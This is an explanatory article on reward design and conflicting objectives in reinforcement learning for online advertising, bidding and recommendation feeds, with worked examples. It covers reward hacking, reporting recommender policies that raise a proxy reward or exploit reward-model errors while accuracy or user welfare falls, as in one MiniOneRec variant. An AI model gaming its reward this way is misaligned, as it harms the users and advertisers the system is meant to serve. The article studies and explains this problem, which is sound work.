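# Reward design and conflicting objectives in reinforcement learning for online advertising and recommendation

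## How advertising and recommendation become reinforcement learning problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that maximize its total numerical reward. Companies use it to bid for advertising space, place advertisements, and choose the next video, song or post a person sees. Cai and Björklund write in *Reinforcement Learning in Online Advertising* (2025) that it often supports the central decisions in advertising.

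The reward has to be something a computer can count, such as clicks, minutes watched, purchases or return visits. The target objective, which is what the designers, users or advertisers want, is usually harder to count, so a measurable proxy reward is used instead. Sometimes a system raises its proxy reward while the target objective stagnates or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. Most platforms also care about several measures that conflict with each other. For example, an extra advertisement earns money today but may annoy the person who sees it.

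### From a page request to a ranked page

When someone opens a feed, the platform has to pick a short list from a catalogue that may hold millions of items. Large systems do this in stages. A retrieval stage narrows the catalogue to a set of candidates, about 2,000 per request on the home feed of the image-sharing site Pinterest, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026). A ranking stage scores every candidate, and a re-ranking stage may then adjust the list as a whole, for instance to make it more varied. Ranking models are too slow to run on the full catalogue. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also learn only from items that were already relevant, so they are unreliable on the rest.

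The social network X offers a complete public example. It released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports, and updated it in May. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from elsewhere that a retrieval model finds, and discards duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen reactions, from a like or a reply to muting the author. X (2026) gives the formula that combines them:

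score = Σ weight × P(action)

The system gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. If a like counted 1 and a block −20 (invented numbers), a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block would score 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, lower than a post that nobody would react to. After scoring, the system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, keeps the highest-scoring posts and adds advertisements.

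Google chooses advertisements by running an auction every time someone searches or visits a site that shows them, with a separate auction for each location on the page. The highest bid does not always win, because Google also considers the quality of the advertisement and of the page it leads to, minimum quality thresholds, and the context of the search. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that Facebook's auction combines the bid with the probability of the result the advertiser wants. This reflects the expected value of each impression, or showing of the advertisement. A bid of $2 per click with a click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) of 1% is worth 2 cents per impression, while a bid of $1 with a rate of 3% is worth 3 cents.

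Nothing so far requires reinforcement learning. Engineers use supervised learning to train the prediction models on past examples, so that they forecast whether a click or a purchase will follow. People choose the weights used to combine these predictions. At Pinterest, a cross-functional leadership team traditionally set the weights for advertising, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Many deployed rankers consist only of supervised predictors and a weighted sum, and a badly chosen metric can harm their users just as it can in a system that learns by reinforcement.

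### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the same process as a series of decisions. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The rule that picks the action, usually a neural network, is the policy. For a recommender, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, map the terms as follows: the state is what the system knows about the user, including recent items of interest; the action is the item it recommends; the reward comes from the user's feedback. Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode such as a session or a campaign. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, write it as

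G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters.

Matveev and colleagues apply this to a music feed. Their reward is 1 if the listener likes a track, plus a tenth of the fraction played, and γ is 0.9. The same reward could be used to choose between two clips in a video feed. The user would like the first clip, watch it to the end and then close the app, for a return of 1.1. The user would watch the second to the end without liking it, for a reward of 0.1, but it would lead to two more clips that the user likes and finishes. Its return is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 1.98. A policy trained on the return would therefore pick the second clip, even though the first has the higher immediate reward and would be chosen by a policy that maximizes only the next reward.

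For a bidder, the sequence of decisions is a day of auctions paid for from one budget. *Auto-bidding* software sets an advertiser's bid in each auction, given a budget and a goal. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) describes the standard form for an auction in which the winner pays the market price set by competing bids. The software bids each impression's value times a scaling factor, which it resets at fixed intervals. Suppose an advertiser has $100 for the day and values every impression at $2. In the morning, 100 impressions are available at a market price of $1 each, and in the evening, 200 are available at $0.50 each. With a factor of 0.6, the software bids $1.20 and spends the whole budget by noon on impressions worth $200. With a factor of 0.3, it bids $0.60, wins nothing until evening, and then buys impressions worth $400 for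 the same $100.

Nobody knows in the morning what prices will be in the evening, so the policy has to infer them from its state. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026), the state consists of the time left, the budget left, the rate of spending and measures of cost-efficiency, and the action is a change to the bidding parameters. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes such a bidder built at Meta, where one campaign is one episode and a single step may cover thousands of auctions. The reward at each step is the total value of the auctions won. In principle the state also includes every competing campaign, but the bidder cannot see those and works mainly from information about its own campaign.

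Discount factors differ greatly between the two settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a bidder that acts once a minute in week-long campaigns with γ = 0.9998, so a reward about 2.4 days away counts half as much as an immediate one. With the music feed's γ of 0.9, a reward counts half as much when it is six or seven tracks away.

Some systems called reinforcement learning do not look ahead. Zhou and colleagues set γ to 0, so their policy chooses ranking weights for each request based only on that request's reward. Yang and colleagues also consider a single step, for simplicity, and judge from a live experiment that this works well enough. Such a one-step problem is a *contextual bandit*. Lin and colleagues exclude bandits from their survey because they consider them different from full reinforcement learning.

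In generative recommendation, a newer design, a model generates an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence, and reinforcement learning steers it towards items that score well. In *OneMall* (2026), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the scores come from the ranking model already in service. The steps in the sequence are the pieces of an identifier, not a user's successive visits. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec, a related Kuaishou system, learns to match its ranker rather than to optimise long-term reward.

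### Why companies use it, and why they train on logs

The main appeal of reinforcement learning for advertising and recommendation is that it can account for delayed effects. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) notes, in a case study with data from a large company's website, that showing the advertisement a visitor is most likely to click now does not necessarily produce the most clicks over that visitor's lifetime. *RecoMind* (2025) similarly says that recommenders optimized for immediate reactions gain in the short term but can end up showing repetitive, narrow content. Optimizing over a longer horizon carries a different risk, because a policy that accumulates reward over weeks can also raise it by changing what users want or how they behave, an effect known as preference influence.

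Budgets are the other reason. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* explains that Facebook adjusts an advertiser's bid over the day by default, and that the money may otherwise run out before the day ends. OpenAI's *Budget pacing* says the company's advertising service also paces spending, and may slow delivery when a campaign with a fixed total budget spends ahead of schedule. Neither page mentions reinforcement learning, and pacing does not depend on it. *DRIVE* (2026) says that early bidders used fixed formulas and thermostat-like feedback controllers, and that researchers brought in reinforcement learning because fixed strategies were short-sighted.

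Learning by trial and error on live traffic is expensive. Korenkevych and colleagues warn that at some scales even a slightly sub-optimal bidding policy can lose a company millions of dollars within hours. Meta therefore ran its existing bidding rule with slight random variation, logged the results, and trained on the logs alone. It then deployed only the rule's improved settings and discarded the neural networks. *DRIVE* calls this offline approach dominant in auto-bidding. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* calls live learning unfeasible, which is too strong, because Korenkevych and colleagues cite a 2022 system that learned in production while a trusted older policy limited the risk.

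Logs, however, record only how people reacted to what the old policy showed them. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) uses a model to predict the missing reactions. The missing data also make it hard to judge a new policy before launch, and Matveev and colleagues describe two basic remedies. The first is to simulate users with a learned model, which gives steady estimates that may be badly wrong where the logs contain little data. The second is to reweight the logged outcomes, giving more weight to actions that the new policy is more likely to take than the old one was. This estimate is unbiased if the engineers know the old policy's probabilities and that policy sometimes took every action the new one would take. But the weights multiply along a sequence. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten logged actions, that session gets a weight of 1,024, and a handful of sessions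 can decide the result. Zhou and colleagues avoid the multiplication by looking only one step ahead, and they gather their logs by choosing uniformly at random among 49 settings of two ranking weights.

The last check before launch is usually an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns users or requests to two versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the change. Teams often add guardrail metrics, which they do not try to improve but which must not get worse. The effects can be tiny. Zhou and colleagues count a 0.13% rise in successful sessions, a core engagement metric at Pinterest, as a significant gain.

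### Five ways to go wrong

People use "reward hacking" loosely for almost any disappointing result. Five different faults can lie behind one, and they call for different repairs.

- Omission: the reward leaves out something that matters. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *DEAR*, observed that most advertising systems based on reinforcement learning optimised revenue and ignored the harm that advertisements may do to the user's experience.
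- Learning failure: the reward is right but the policy does not learn from it. Yang and colleagues found that training did not converge when the policy could choose any positive weights and had too few examples to learn from.
- Bad combination: each objective is sound, but the system weighs them wrongly against one another. Zhou and colleagues describe ranking weights that go stale because engineers keep retraining the prediction models underneath them.
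- Reward-model error: a model trained to predict value supplies the reward, and the policy finds its mistakes. In one variant of *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source recommender, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the recommendations fell.
- Metric gaming: creators, advertisers or fraudsters change their behaviour to score well. On a feed that rewards reposts, an author could run a prize draw open only to people who repost.

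Omission, bad combination and metric gaming can all occur without reinforcement learning, in a supervised ranker that uses a weighted sum. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, on the code that Twitter released before it became X, gives an example of omission in such a system. It warns that ranking by involuntary signals, such as pausing over a post, amplifies trashy content that people stare at but would never choose to share. The article found no sign of pausing in Twitter's formula, but X's 2026 list of predicted reactions includes it as "dwell".

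Learning failures often have ordinary causes. In the website case study of 2020, only about 0.38% of steps brought any reward when the system chose between two classes of advertisement at random, so it learned nothing from most visits. In generative recommendation, *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces unstable training to the update rule. With a common method, a few recommendations marked as bad can produce ever larger corrections and dominate training.

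Telling these faults apart requires more than one metric. If the reward never rises, the problem is probably in the learning. If a reward model's predictions rise but the clicks or purchases it predicts do not, the policy is probably exploiting the model. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) identifies this as a risk of relying on reward models alone and adds feedback from real users to counter it. If real clicks also rise but users are still worse off, the reward has left something out. These signs can mislead. *MiniOneRec* offers reward hacking only as a hypothesis for its own result, and no single curve can distinguish an inaccurate reward model from an accurate one that measures the wrong thing.

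### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can show that optimising a proxy must go wrong under stated assumptions, but a real platform may not meet them. Offline tests let researchers change the reward while holding everything else fixed, although gaps in the logs make the results less reliable. In simulations, researchers can let a policy change users' tastes over many months, which would be hard to justify with real people, but simulated users respond only as they were programmed or trained to.

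Live experiments give the firmest evidence of cause and effect, but they cover only the weeks they ran and the outcomes they measured, so they can miss a slow loss of trust. Outside auditors, working with test accounts or data donated by volunteers, can document what a deployed system shows people, but they rarely see the reward and so can seldom tell which of the five faults is present. Company records, court filings and regulators' findings sometimes reveal the reward and what managers knew about it. Because these documents reach the public through leaks and lawsuits, they favour cases where something went wrong and are a poor guide to how common such cases are.

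## Which rewards the published systems use

Most of what outsiders know about the rewards in deployed systems comes from technical papers by company engineers, and few of these papers discuss rewards at length. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that most research on reinforcement learning for recommendation takes the reward as given, and often assumes that clicks and viewing time show how much people value what they see. Recommenders usually reward clicks, viewing time, return visits, survey answers, or a mix of these. In advertising systems, the reward is the value of the auctions won, the expected income from an advertisement, or the purchases credited to it.

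### Clicks, likes and purchases

The simplest reward is 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. Clicks are plentiful and arrive within seconds, and each is tied to a particular item, so there is little doubt about which choice led to it. The 2020 website study, for example, optimized for clicks.

A click shows only that a title or picture looked promising, so a misleading headline earns the same reward as an accurate one if equally many people click. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues warn in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* that optimizing the click-through rate promotes clickbait, and they cite studies in which clicks were sometimes a sign of dissatisfaction.

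Click-through rates are also weak predictors of a new product's later sales. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2021 system at Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, that estimates a new product's value over its early life. The system works in daily steps with a discount factor of 0.5. Taobao ranked products by a mix of this estimate and the predicted click-through rate. In a one-week live test, new products got 8.67% more page views and 18.03% more sales by value than under ranking by click-through rate alone.

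Likes reveal more about a person's opinion, but Christakopoulou and colleagues found that most users rarely press such buttons. The music reward of Matveev and colleagues gives one point for a like plus a tenth of the fraction played, so tracks that nobody rates provide a small signal. Listeners who use the button still influence the reward more, since one like is worth as much as ten complete plays. The researchers tested this reward on a public dataset, not on a live service.

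### Watch time

YouTube's recommender is the best-known early example of reinforcement learning on a large video platform. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained it with REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Here the return covered the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. The policy picked candidates from millions of videos, and a separate model ranked them. A recommended video that the user did not click received zero reward. Otherwise, the paper says only that the reward was "designed to reflect different user activities". It mentions clicks and watch time as signs of satisfaction but gives no formula.

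The paper's main measure in live experiments was total viewing time, and the engineers' interpretation of the results shows how loosely such measures are related to enjoyment. In one experiment, viewing time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which the engineers took as a sign of greater enjoyment. In the next, viewing time rose by 0.85% while the number of videos fell by 0.16%, which they also considered an improvement. Both experiments changed the learning method but not the reward. According to the 2026 survey, the YouTube team never tested separately whether looking hours ahead contributed to the gains.

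A misleading title can earn a click more easily than watch time, because a disappointed viewer can leave. But watch time depends heavily on video length. Without replays, a 20-second clip can earn at most 20 seconds, so rewarding total watch time can push a policy towards long videos, including ones that people abandon halfway. Dividing by length, as the music reward does, tends to favour short clips, because they are easier to finish.

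### Kuaishou's duration-aware reward

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more careful correction for the advantage that long videos have when the reward is based on playing time. The system compares each view only with the same user's earlier views of videos of similar length. Kuaishou's engineers based the reward on playing time because it is their densest signal and correlates closely with the two outcomes they care about most, time spent in the app and a measure of seven-day retention.

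The system first sorts those earlier views into groups by video length. The groups widen as videos get longer, because short videos are common and long ones are rare. Suppose each group spans a doubling of length, so that one covers 16 to 32 seconds and another 128 to 256 seconds. The score of a new view is then

score = earlier views in the group with equal or shorter playing time ÷ all earlier views in the group

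Take a user who watches 60 seconds of a 200-second video and all of a 20-second clip, and who has ten earlier views in each group (the numbers are invented):

| | Long video | Short clip |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 200 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Playing time | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Earlier views that were no longer | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reward, if the cutoff is 0.8 | 0 | +1 |

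The user watched the long video for three times as long as the clip, so raw watch time ranks it first. The duration-aware score ranks the clip first because the user stayed with it longer than they usually do with short videos, and left the long video sooner than they usually leave long ones.

The system sorts all the views in a training batch by score and gives +1 to the top quarter. A view that the user marked with "dislike" gets −1, however long it lasted. Everything else gets 0 and is left out of this stage of training. The cutoff is high so that the system learns only from clear successes. Kuaishou's engineers consider the definition strict enough to use these rewards directly in the training update, without the usual step of rescaling them against an average.

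Some of the bias remains. In the example, a 17-second clip and a 31-second clip fall into the same group, and if a user finishes both, the longer one scores higher. Narrower groups would reduce the problem but leave fewer earlier views to compare with. The score is also relative, so if everything a user watched became less worthwhile, some views would still score above the user's recent average, and about a quarter of each batch would still count as positive. Swiping away after one second carries no penalty unless the user also presses "dislike".

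Rewards based on real user feedback avoid only one kind of reward hacking, although the report claims more broadly that they avoid reward hacking. They cannot inherit the errors of a learned reward model, which the previous version of OneRec relied on, but playing time is still a proxy. The report itself lists as a limitation that a rule links short-term and long-term value, and that the model does not optimize long-term value directly. This reward does not include likes, follows or comments, and in live tests it favoured time in the app, while the learned reward model favoured those interactions.

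### Return visits

A retention reward depends on whether, or how soon, people come back. Kuaishou's 2023 retention system trained its policy to minimize the sum of the gaps between a user's visits. This reward can reflect dissatisfaction that watch time misses, since a long session can leave a person fed up with the app.

The drawback is that a single gap between sessions is used to score a whole session, which may contain dozens of videos. The gap also depends on work, sleep and holidays, so learning which videos mattered takes a great deal of data. People may also return quickly without being glad to be back. Two years later, OneRec-V2 based its reward on playing time and used seven-day retention only to evaluate the result.

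Netflix faces a harder version of this problem, because members decide only about once a month whether to stay, and most stay whatever it recommends. Its engineers therefore developed proxy rewards for individual titles, based on what a member does after pressing play. For example, finishing a season quickly suggests more satisfaction than watching ten minutes of a film. Some of these signals take weeks to arrive, so Netflix predicts them from the member's early behaviour, which means the reward can again contain prediction errors.

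Notifications are a more direct way to bring people back. The 2026 survey describes Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook used to decide whether to send or drop each notification. The reward combined the user's activity and interactions with a penalty for sending. Without the penalty, an ignored notification would not lower the reward, so training would favor sending almost everything.

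### Survey answers

Rewards can also come from user surveys. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, first posted in 2022 by Christakopoulou and colleagues, most of them at Google, uses surveys in which users rate a recently viewed item from one to five stars. In more than two million rated views, people who had watched or read the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings, so completion alone misses much of what the surveys measure.

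Only about 2% of people respond, and about one in several thousand recorded interactions has a rating. The team therefore trained a second network to predict the probability that a user would give each item they consumed four or five stars. The reward is engagement multiplied by this probability if the probability exceeds 0.75, and zero otherwise.

The cutoff can change which of two views earns more. Suppose engagement is measured in minutes watched. Under plain multiplication, a 10-minute view with a predicted probability of 0.9 earns 9, and a 15-minute view with a probability of 0.7 earns 10.5. With the cutoff, the first view still earns 9 but the second earns nothing. In live tests, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the cutoff did both.

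This reward captures opinions that behaviour does not show, such as whether a video was misleading or useful. It has three weaknesses. First, people who answer surveys may differ from those who do not, and most of the recorded ratings were high, possibly because people prefer to rate things they liked. To stop the network from predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything, the team gave unsatisfied answers three to five times as much weight in training and corrected the probabilities afterwards. Second, the predictions can be wrong, and a policy may learn to favour items whose predicted satisfaction is too high. Third, the reward is still multiplied by engagement, so if two items are equally satisfying, the one that takes more time gets a higher reward.

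### Rewards for bidding

Meta's production bidder, introduced earlier as an example of training on logs, has one of the most fully documented rewards in advertising. Korenkevych and colleagues define the reward at each step as

reward = Σ value of auction i × (1 if won, 0 if lost)

where the value may be, for example, that of a conversion, meaning an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. If the bidder wins three auctions worth $0.10, $0.40 and $0.40, the reward is $0.90, whatever it paid. Prices matter only because the budget is limited. Unspent money earns nothing, so the policy has no reason to save it, even when the remaining impressions are poor value.

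At each step, the policy chooses one number, and the auction system multiplies it by each impression's predicted conversion rate to get the bid. If the number is $20, the bid is 10 cents for an impression with a predicted rate of 0.5% and 40 cents for one with a rate of 2%. The policy has no control over these predictions, so it cannot correct predictions that are too high for one kind of impression and too low for another.

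The bidding rule that Meta tuned in this way is a formula with a couple of dozen settings. Korenkevych and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simpler rule, which raises the bid when the share of its budget a campaign has spent is smaller than the share of opportunities that have passed. According to the 2026 survey, the training data covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns in one-minute steps. The random variation in the logged bids, typically about 5%, lowered performance by roughly half a percent while it lasted. In two week-long live tests, each covering about 50 billion impressions, the new settings then improved Meta's own performance metric by 0.17% and 0.16% over the old ones. The tests did not compare different rewards or measure how well Meta's metric reflects what advertisers want.

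An earlier bidder at Alibaba, also described in the survey, used the value of purchases as its reward and adjusted its bidding once an hour. For ten advertisers who did not compete for the same keywords, it raised purchases per unit of cost by 35.04% over the platform's ordinary keyword bidding. With a thousand competing advertisers, the gain was only 6.29%, because each bidder's reward ignored how its bids hurt the others. This omission is easy to miss when only one campaign is trained at a time. Alibaba then added the total purchases of all advertisers to each bidder's reward, and the gain rose to 13.01%.

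### Rewards for placing advertisements

A platform that decides which advertisement to show can use its expected income as the reward, calculated as the product of bid and predicted probability, as in Facebook's auction. This reward is immediately available for every candidate, including advertisements that nobody has seen yet. However, any error in the prediction carries over to the reward. If an advertiser bids $2 per click and the predicted click-through rate is 1% but the true rate is 0.5%, the reward is 2 cents for an impression worth 1 cent, and training on this reward cannot reveal the error. Pinterest's ranking utility combines several such predictions with other goals.

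Income also leaves out the person who sees the advertisement. DEAR, the 2019 system of Zhao and colleagues, decided whether to insert an advertisement into a list of short videos, which one, and where. Its reward was

reward = income from the advertisement + α × (1 if the user continues, −1 if the user leaves)

with α setting the importance of keeping the user. Suppose an advertisement brings in 1 unit of income and raises the chance that the user leaves from 10% to 30%. The average of the second term falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so, looking one step ahead, showing the advertisement pays only if α is below 2.5. The measure is crude. A user who is annoyed but stays counts the same as one who is content, and a user who leaves because the bus has arrived counts as a failure. Even so, it put a price on the harm that advertisements do to the experience.

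Later work has moved towards the results that advertisers pay for. *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning for Online Advertising in Recommender Systems* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba and several universities, describes a policy that chooses the channel through which a person sees each advertisement, such as search results, display advertisements or short videos. The reward is the gain from each exposure, such as a click or conversion, minus half the cost of the exposure, rescaled to a standard range. Before rescaling, an exposure that costs 0.4 has a reward of 0.8 if it brings a conversion worth 1, and −0.2 if nothing happens. The cost term discourages showing expensive advertisements to people who are unlikely to respond.

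Conversions are closer to the advertiser's goal than clicks, but they are much rarer, and someone has to decide which advertisement gets the credit. A person may see a video advertisement on Monday and buy after a search advertisement on Tuesday. One method records the reward at Tuesday's exposure, so Monday's choice gets credit only through the return, the cumulative reward that follows a choice. Multi-touch attribution instead divides the credit among all the advertisements the person saw. Neither method establishes whether the person would have bought the product anyway.

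### Limits of the published record

Companies have little reason to describe a reward that failed, so the papers show which proxies engineers have made to work but almost nothing about how many they tried and dropped. The 2026 survey, which searched well beyond advertising, found that field applications are rare and that few are adequately documented.

The published design can also differ from the deployed one. Taobao's system for new products could in theory adjust something like a price as well as a ranking score, but only the score had an effect in the live service. Kuaishou tested a mixture of its learned reward model and real user feedback, then left the reward model out of its main live test to keep the system simpler. YouTube's paper and Alibaba's test with a thousand advertisers both date from 2018, and the companies may have changed their rewards since.

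## Ways of combining conflicting objectives

Some of the rewards described above already mix two goals, as when DEAR traded advertising income against keeping the user. Engineers can set such a trade-off with weights, with a limit, or by training another model. In every method below, someone still chooses how much of one goal to give up for another, though the choice is sometimes hard to see.

### Weighted sums

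A *scalarisation* is a function that turns several objectives into one number. Linear scalarisation, a weighted sum of the objectives, is "by far the most popular" kind in multi-objective sequential decision-making, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

Yang and colleagues give the weighted sum that ranks advertisements at Pinterest:

score = P(paid action) × bid + Σ weight × P(engagement action), if estimated revenue ≥ reserve price; otherwise 0

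The first term is the estimated revenue, where the paid action is whatever the advertiser bids for, such as a click or a purchase. The second term estimates the value to the user as a weighted sum of the probabilities of actions such as a click, a click followed by more than 30 seconds on the advertiser's page, and a purchase. An advertisement whose estimated revenue is below the reserve price scores zero, regardless of its value to the user.

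In the following example (with invented numbers), the reserve price is 1 cent, and clicks are the only engagement action, with a weight of 50 cents.

| Advertisement | Bid | P(paid action) | Estimated revenue | P(click) | User value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | $20 per purchase | 0.1% | 2.0¢ | 1% | 0.5¢ | 2.5¢ |
| Recipe app | $0.50 per click | 3% | 1.5¢ | 3% | 1.5¢ | 3.0¢ |
| Quiz | $0.10 per click | 8% | 0.8¢ | 8% | 4.0¢ | 0 |

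The recipe app wins, although the shoes would bring in more money. With a click weight of 20 cents, the shoes would win by 2.2 cents to 2.1. Without the reserve price, the quiz would beat both. Pinterest's leadership team, which traditionally sets these numbers, is therefore deciding how much revenue to give up for a click. Yang and colleagues complain that it is often unclear what this manual tuning is meant to maximise, and that fixed weights are the same for every user and season.

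Weighted sums also have a mathematical limit. Suppose a platform can choose among three policies, which score as follows on revenue and satisfaction:

- A: (10, 0)
- B: (0, 10)
- C: (4, 4)

Suppose policy A scores 10 on revenue and 0 on satisfaction, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If revenue has weight w and satisfaction has weight 1 − w, A totals 10w, B totals 10(1 − w), and C always totals 4. The better of A and B totals at least 5, so no weights select C. Yet neither A nor B beats C on both objectives, and a company might well prefer the balanced policy. If C scored 6 on both, it would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, as *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, weighted sums miss any policy whose scores lie inside the convex hull, the outline a string would make if pulled tight around all the policies'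 scores on a graph.

A good reply to this objection is that the platform can mix policies. If it uses A for a random half of its requests and B for the rest, it averages (5, 5), which is better than C on both objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that such mixtures make up for the missing policies whenever randomising is allowed. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K fixed policies is enough to maximise any score that depends on the objectives' averages and rises whenever one of them improves, according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

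The objection therefore matters only if each user must get one fixed policy, or if value is not linear. Suppose users leave for good when their satisfaction falls below 3. Everyone stays under policy C, but a platform that assigns half its users to A and half to B loses the users assigned to A, even though average satisfaction is higher than under C. Switching each user between A and B might avoid this loss if good visits make up for bad ones.

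Even where mixing works, weights are a poor way to control it. With C at (4, 4), raising the revenue weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the selection from B to A, which moves the outcome from (0, 10) to (10, 0). At exactly 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them tie, so the weights give no reason to prefer (5, 5).

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best achievable value by a weight, then minimises the largest result. With a revenue weight of 0.7, it picks A for 70% of requests and B for 30%. The averages are (7, 3), so both weighted shortfalls are 2.1 (0.7 × 3 and 0.3 × 7). With this formula, changing the weight shifts the mixture gradually.

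Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the return is the immediate reward plus the return from the next step onwards. A non-linear score of several totals cannot be split this way, so the best next action can depend on what the system has already earned. In the example from *A Demonstration of Issues*, the learner had to reach a threshold on one objective and then save as much time as possible. It settled on a policy that was Pareto-dominated on average by the intended policy, meaning that the intended policy's average results were at least as good on both objectives and better on one.

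A practical problem with all weighted sums is that an objective's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight. If engineers start recording revenue in cents instead of dollars, its influence grows a hundredfold unless they also change the weight. Similarly, if a retrained model predicts click probabilities that are twice as high, clicks count double even if the weights stay the same.

The second fault is double counting. Every 30-second click is also a click, so if both have a weight of 50 cents, one long visit adds a dollar. When an advertiser pays per click, the click also appears in the revenue term. A $2 bid with a 50-cent click weight ranks like a $2.50 bid with no click weight. A team may intend this, but it can also raise an objective's weight by accident when it adds a prediction that overlaps with an old one.

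### Constraints and bid multipliers

A constraint avoids the need for an exchange rate by limiting one quantity while the system maximises another. Advertisers often state their goals this way, for instance as many conversions as possible for at most $1,000, at no more than $5 each. The auto-bidding problem is then to

maximise Σ xᵢvᵢ

subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B and Σ xᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ xᵢpᵢ ≤ C

Here xᵢ is 1 if the bidder wins auction i and 0 if it loses. The value of the impression is vᵢ, its price is cᵢ, and the number of conversions expected from it is pᵢ. B is the budget, and C is the highest acceptable average cost per conversion (often called cost per action, or CPA).

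With only the budget limit, the best bid has a simple form. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads*, derive it with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a charge on every dollar spent:

1. Replace the limit with the charge, and maximise Σ xᵢvᵢ − λ(Σ xᵢcᵢ − B).
2. Regroup this as Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − λcᵢ) + λB. The last part does not depend on the bids, so the bidder can decide each auction separately.
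3. Win auction i if vᵢ − λcᵢ is positive, that is, if the price is below vᵢ/λ.
4. Bid vᵢ/λ. In a second-price auction the winner pays the highest competing bid, so this bid wins exactly the auctions that are worth winning.
5. Raise λ if the budget would run out early, and lower it if money would be left over.

The multiplier λ measures roughly how much value one more dollar of budget would bring. In the earlier example, with $100 to spend on impressions worth $2 each, any λ between 2 and 4 works. It gives bids between $0.50 and $1, which win all the evening impressions and none of the more expensive morning ones.

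The derivation assumes that values and prices follow the same distribution all day and that competitors do not react. The second assumption can matter, as when the gain from Alibaba's bidder shrank once a thousand advertisers competed. The formula also depends on the type of auction. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the bidder has to estimate its chance of winning at each price. According to *Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (2025), the bid x should then maximise (v − (1 + μ)x) × G(x), where G(x) is that chance and μ is the extra charge for using scarce budget. Suppose that an impression is worth $2, and that a bid of $0.50 wins 40% of the time and a bid of $0.80 wins 60%. The higher bid is better when μ = 0 (0.72 against 0.60), but the lower bid is better when μ = 1 (0.40 against 0.24).

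A limit on the cost per conversion adds a second multiplier, which is also written μ. If the value to be maximised is the number of conversions, the same regrouping gives

bid = v × (1 + μC) ÷ (λ + μ)

When the budget is ample, λ is 0 and the bid becomes v × (C + 1/μ). *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) gives the equivalent formula for a target return on spending. The software bids more than C per expected conversion, which is correct because C limits only the average cost. With a limit of $10, ten conversions at $6 leave room for ten more at $14. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* tells advertisers that some conversions may cost more than the target and some less. An advertiser may still be unknowingly paying $14 for a customer, even if they would never choose to pay that much.

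An average can also be over the limit for part of a day, or for a whole day. If a campaign with a $10 limit pays $45 for its first three conversions, its average is $15 by noon. Six more conversions at $7.50 would bring the average down to exactly $10, but if the afternoon goes badly, the campaign ends the day over the limit. Budgets can work similarly. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* says that most campaigns may spend up to twice their average daily budget on a single day, but no more than 30.4 times that budget in a month. An advertiser who enters $10 may therefore pay $20 on one day but no more than $304 in the month.

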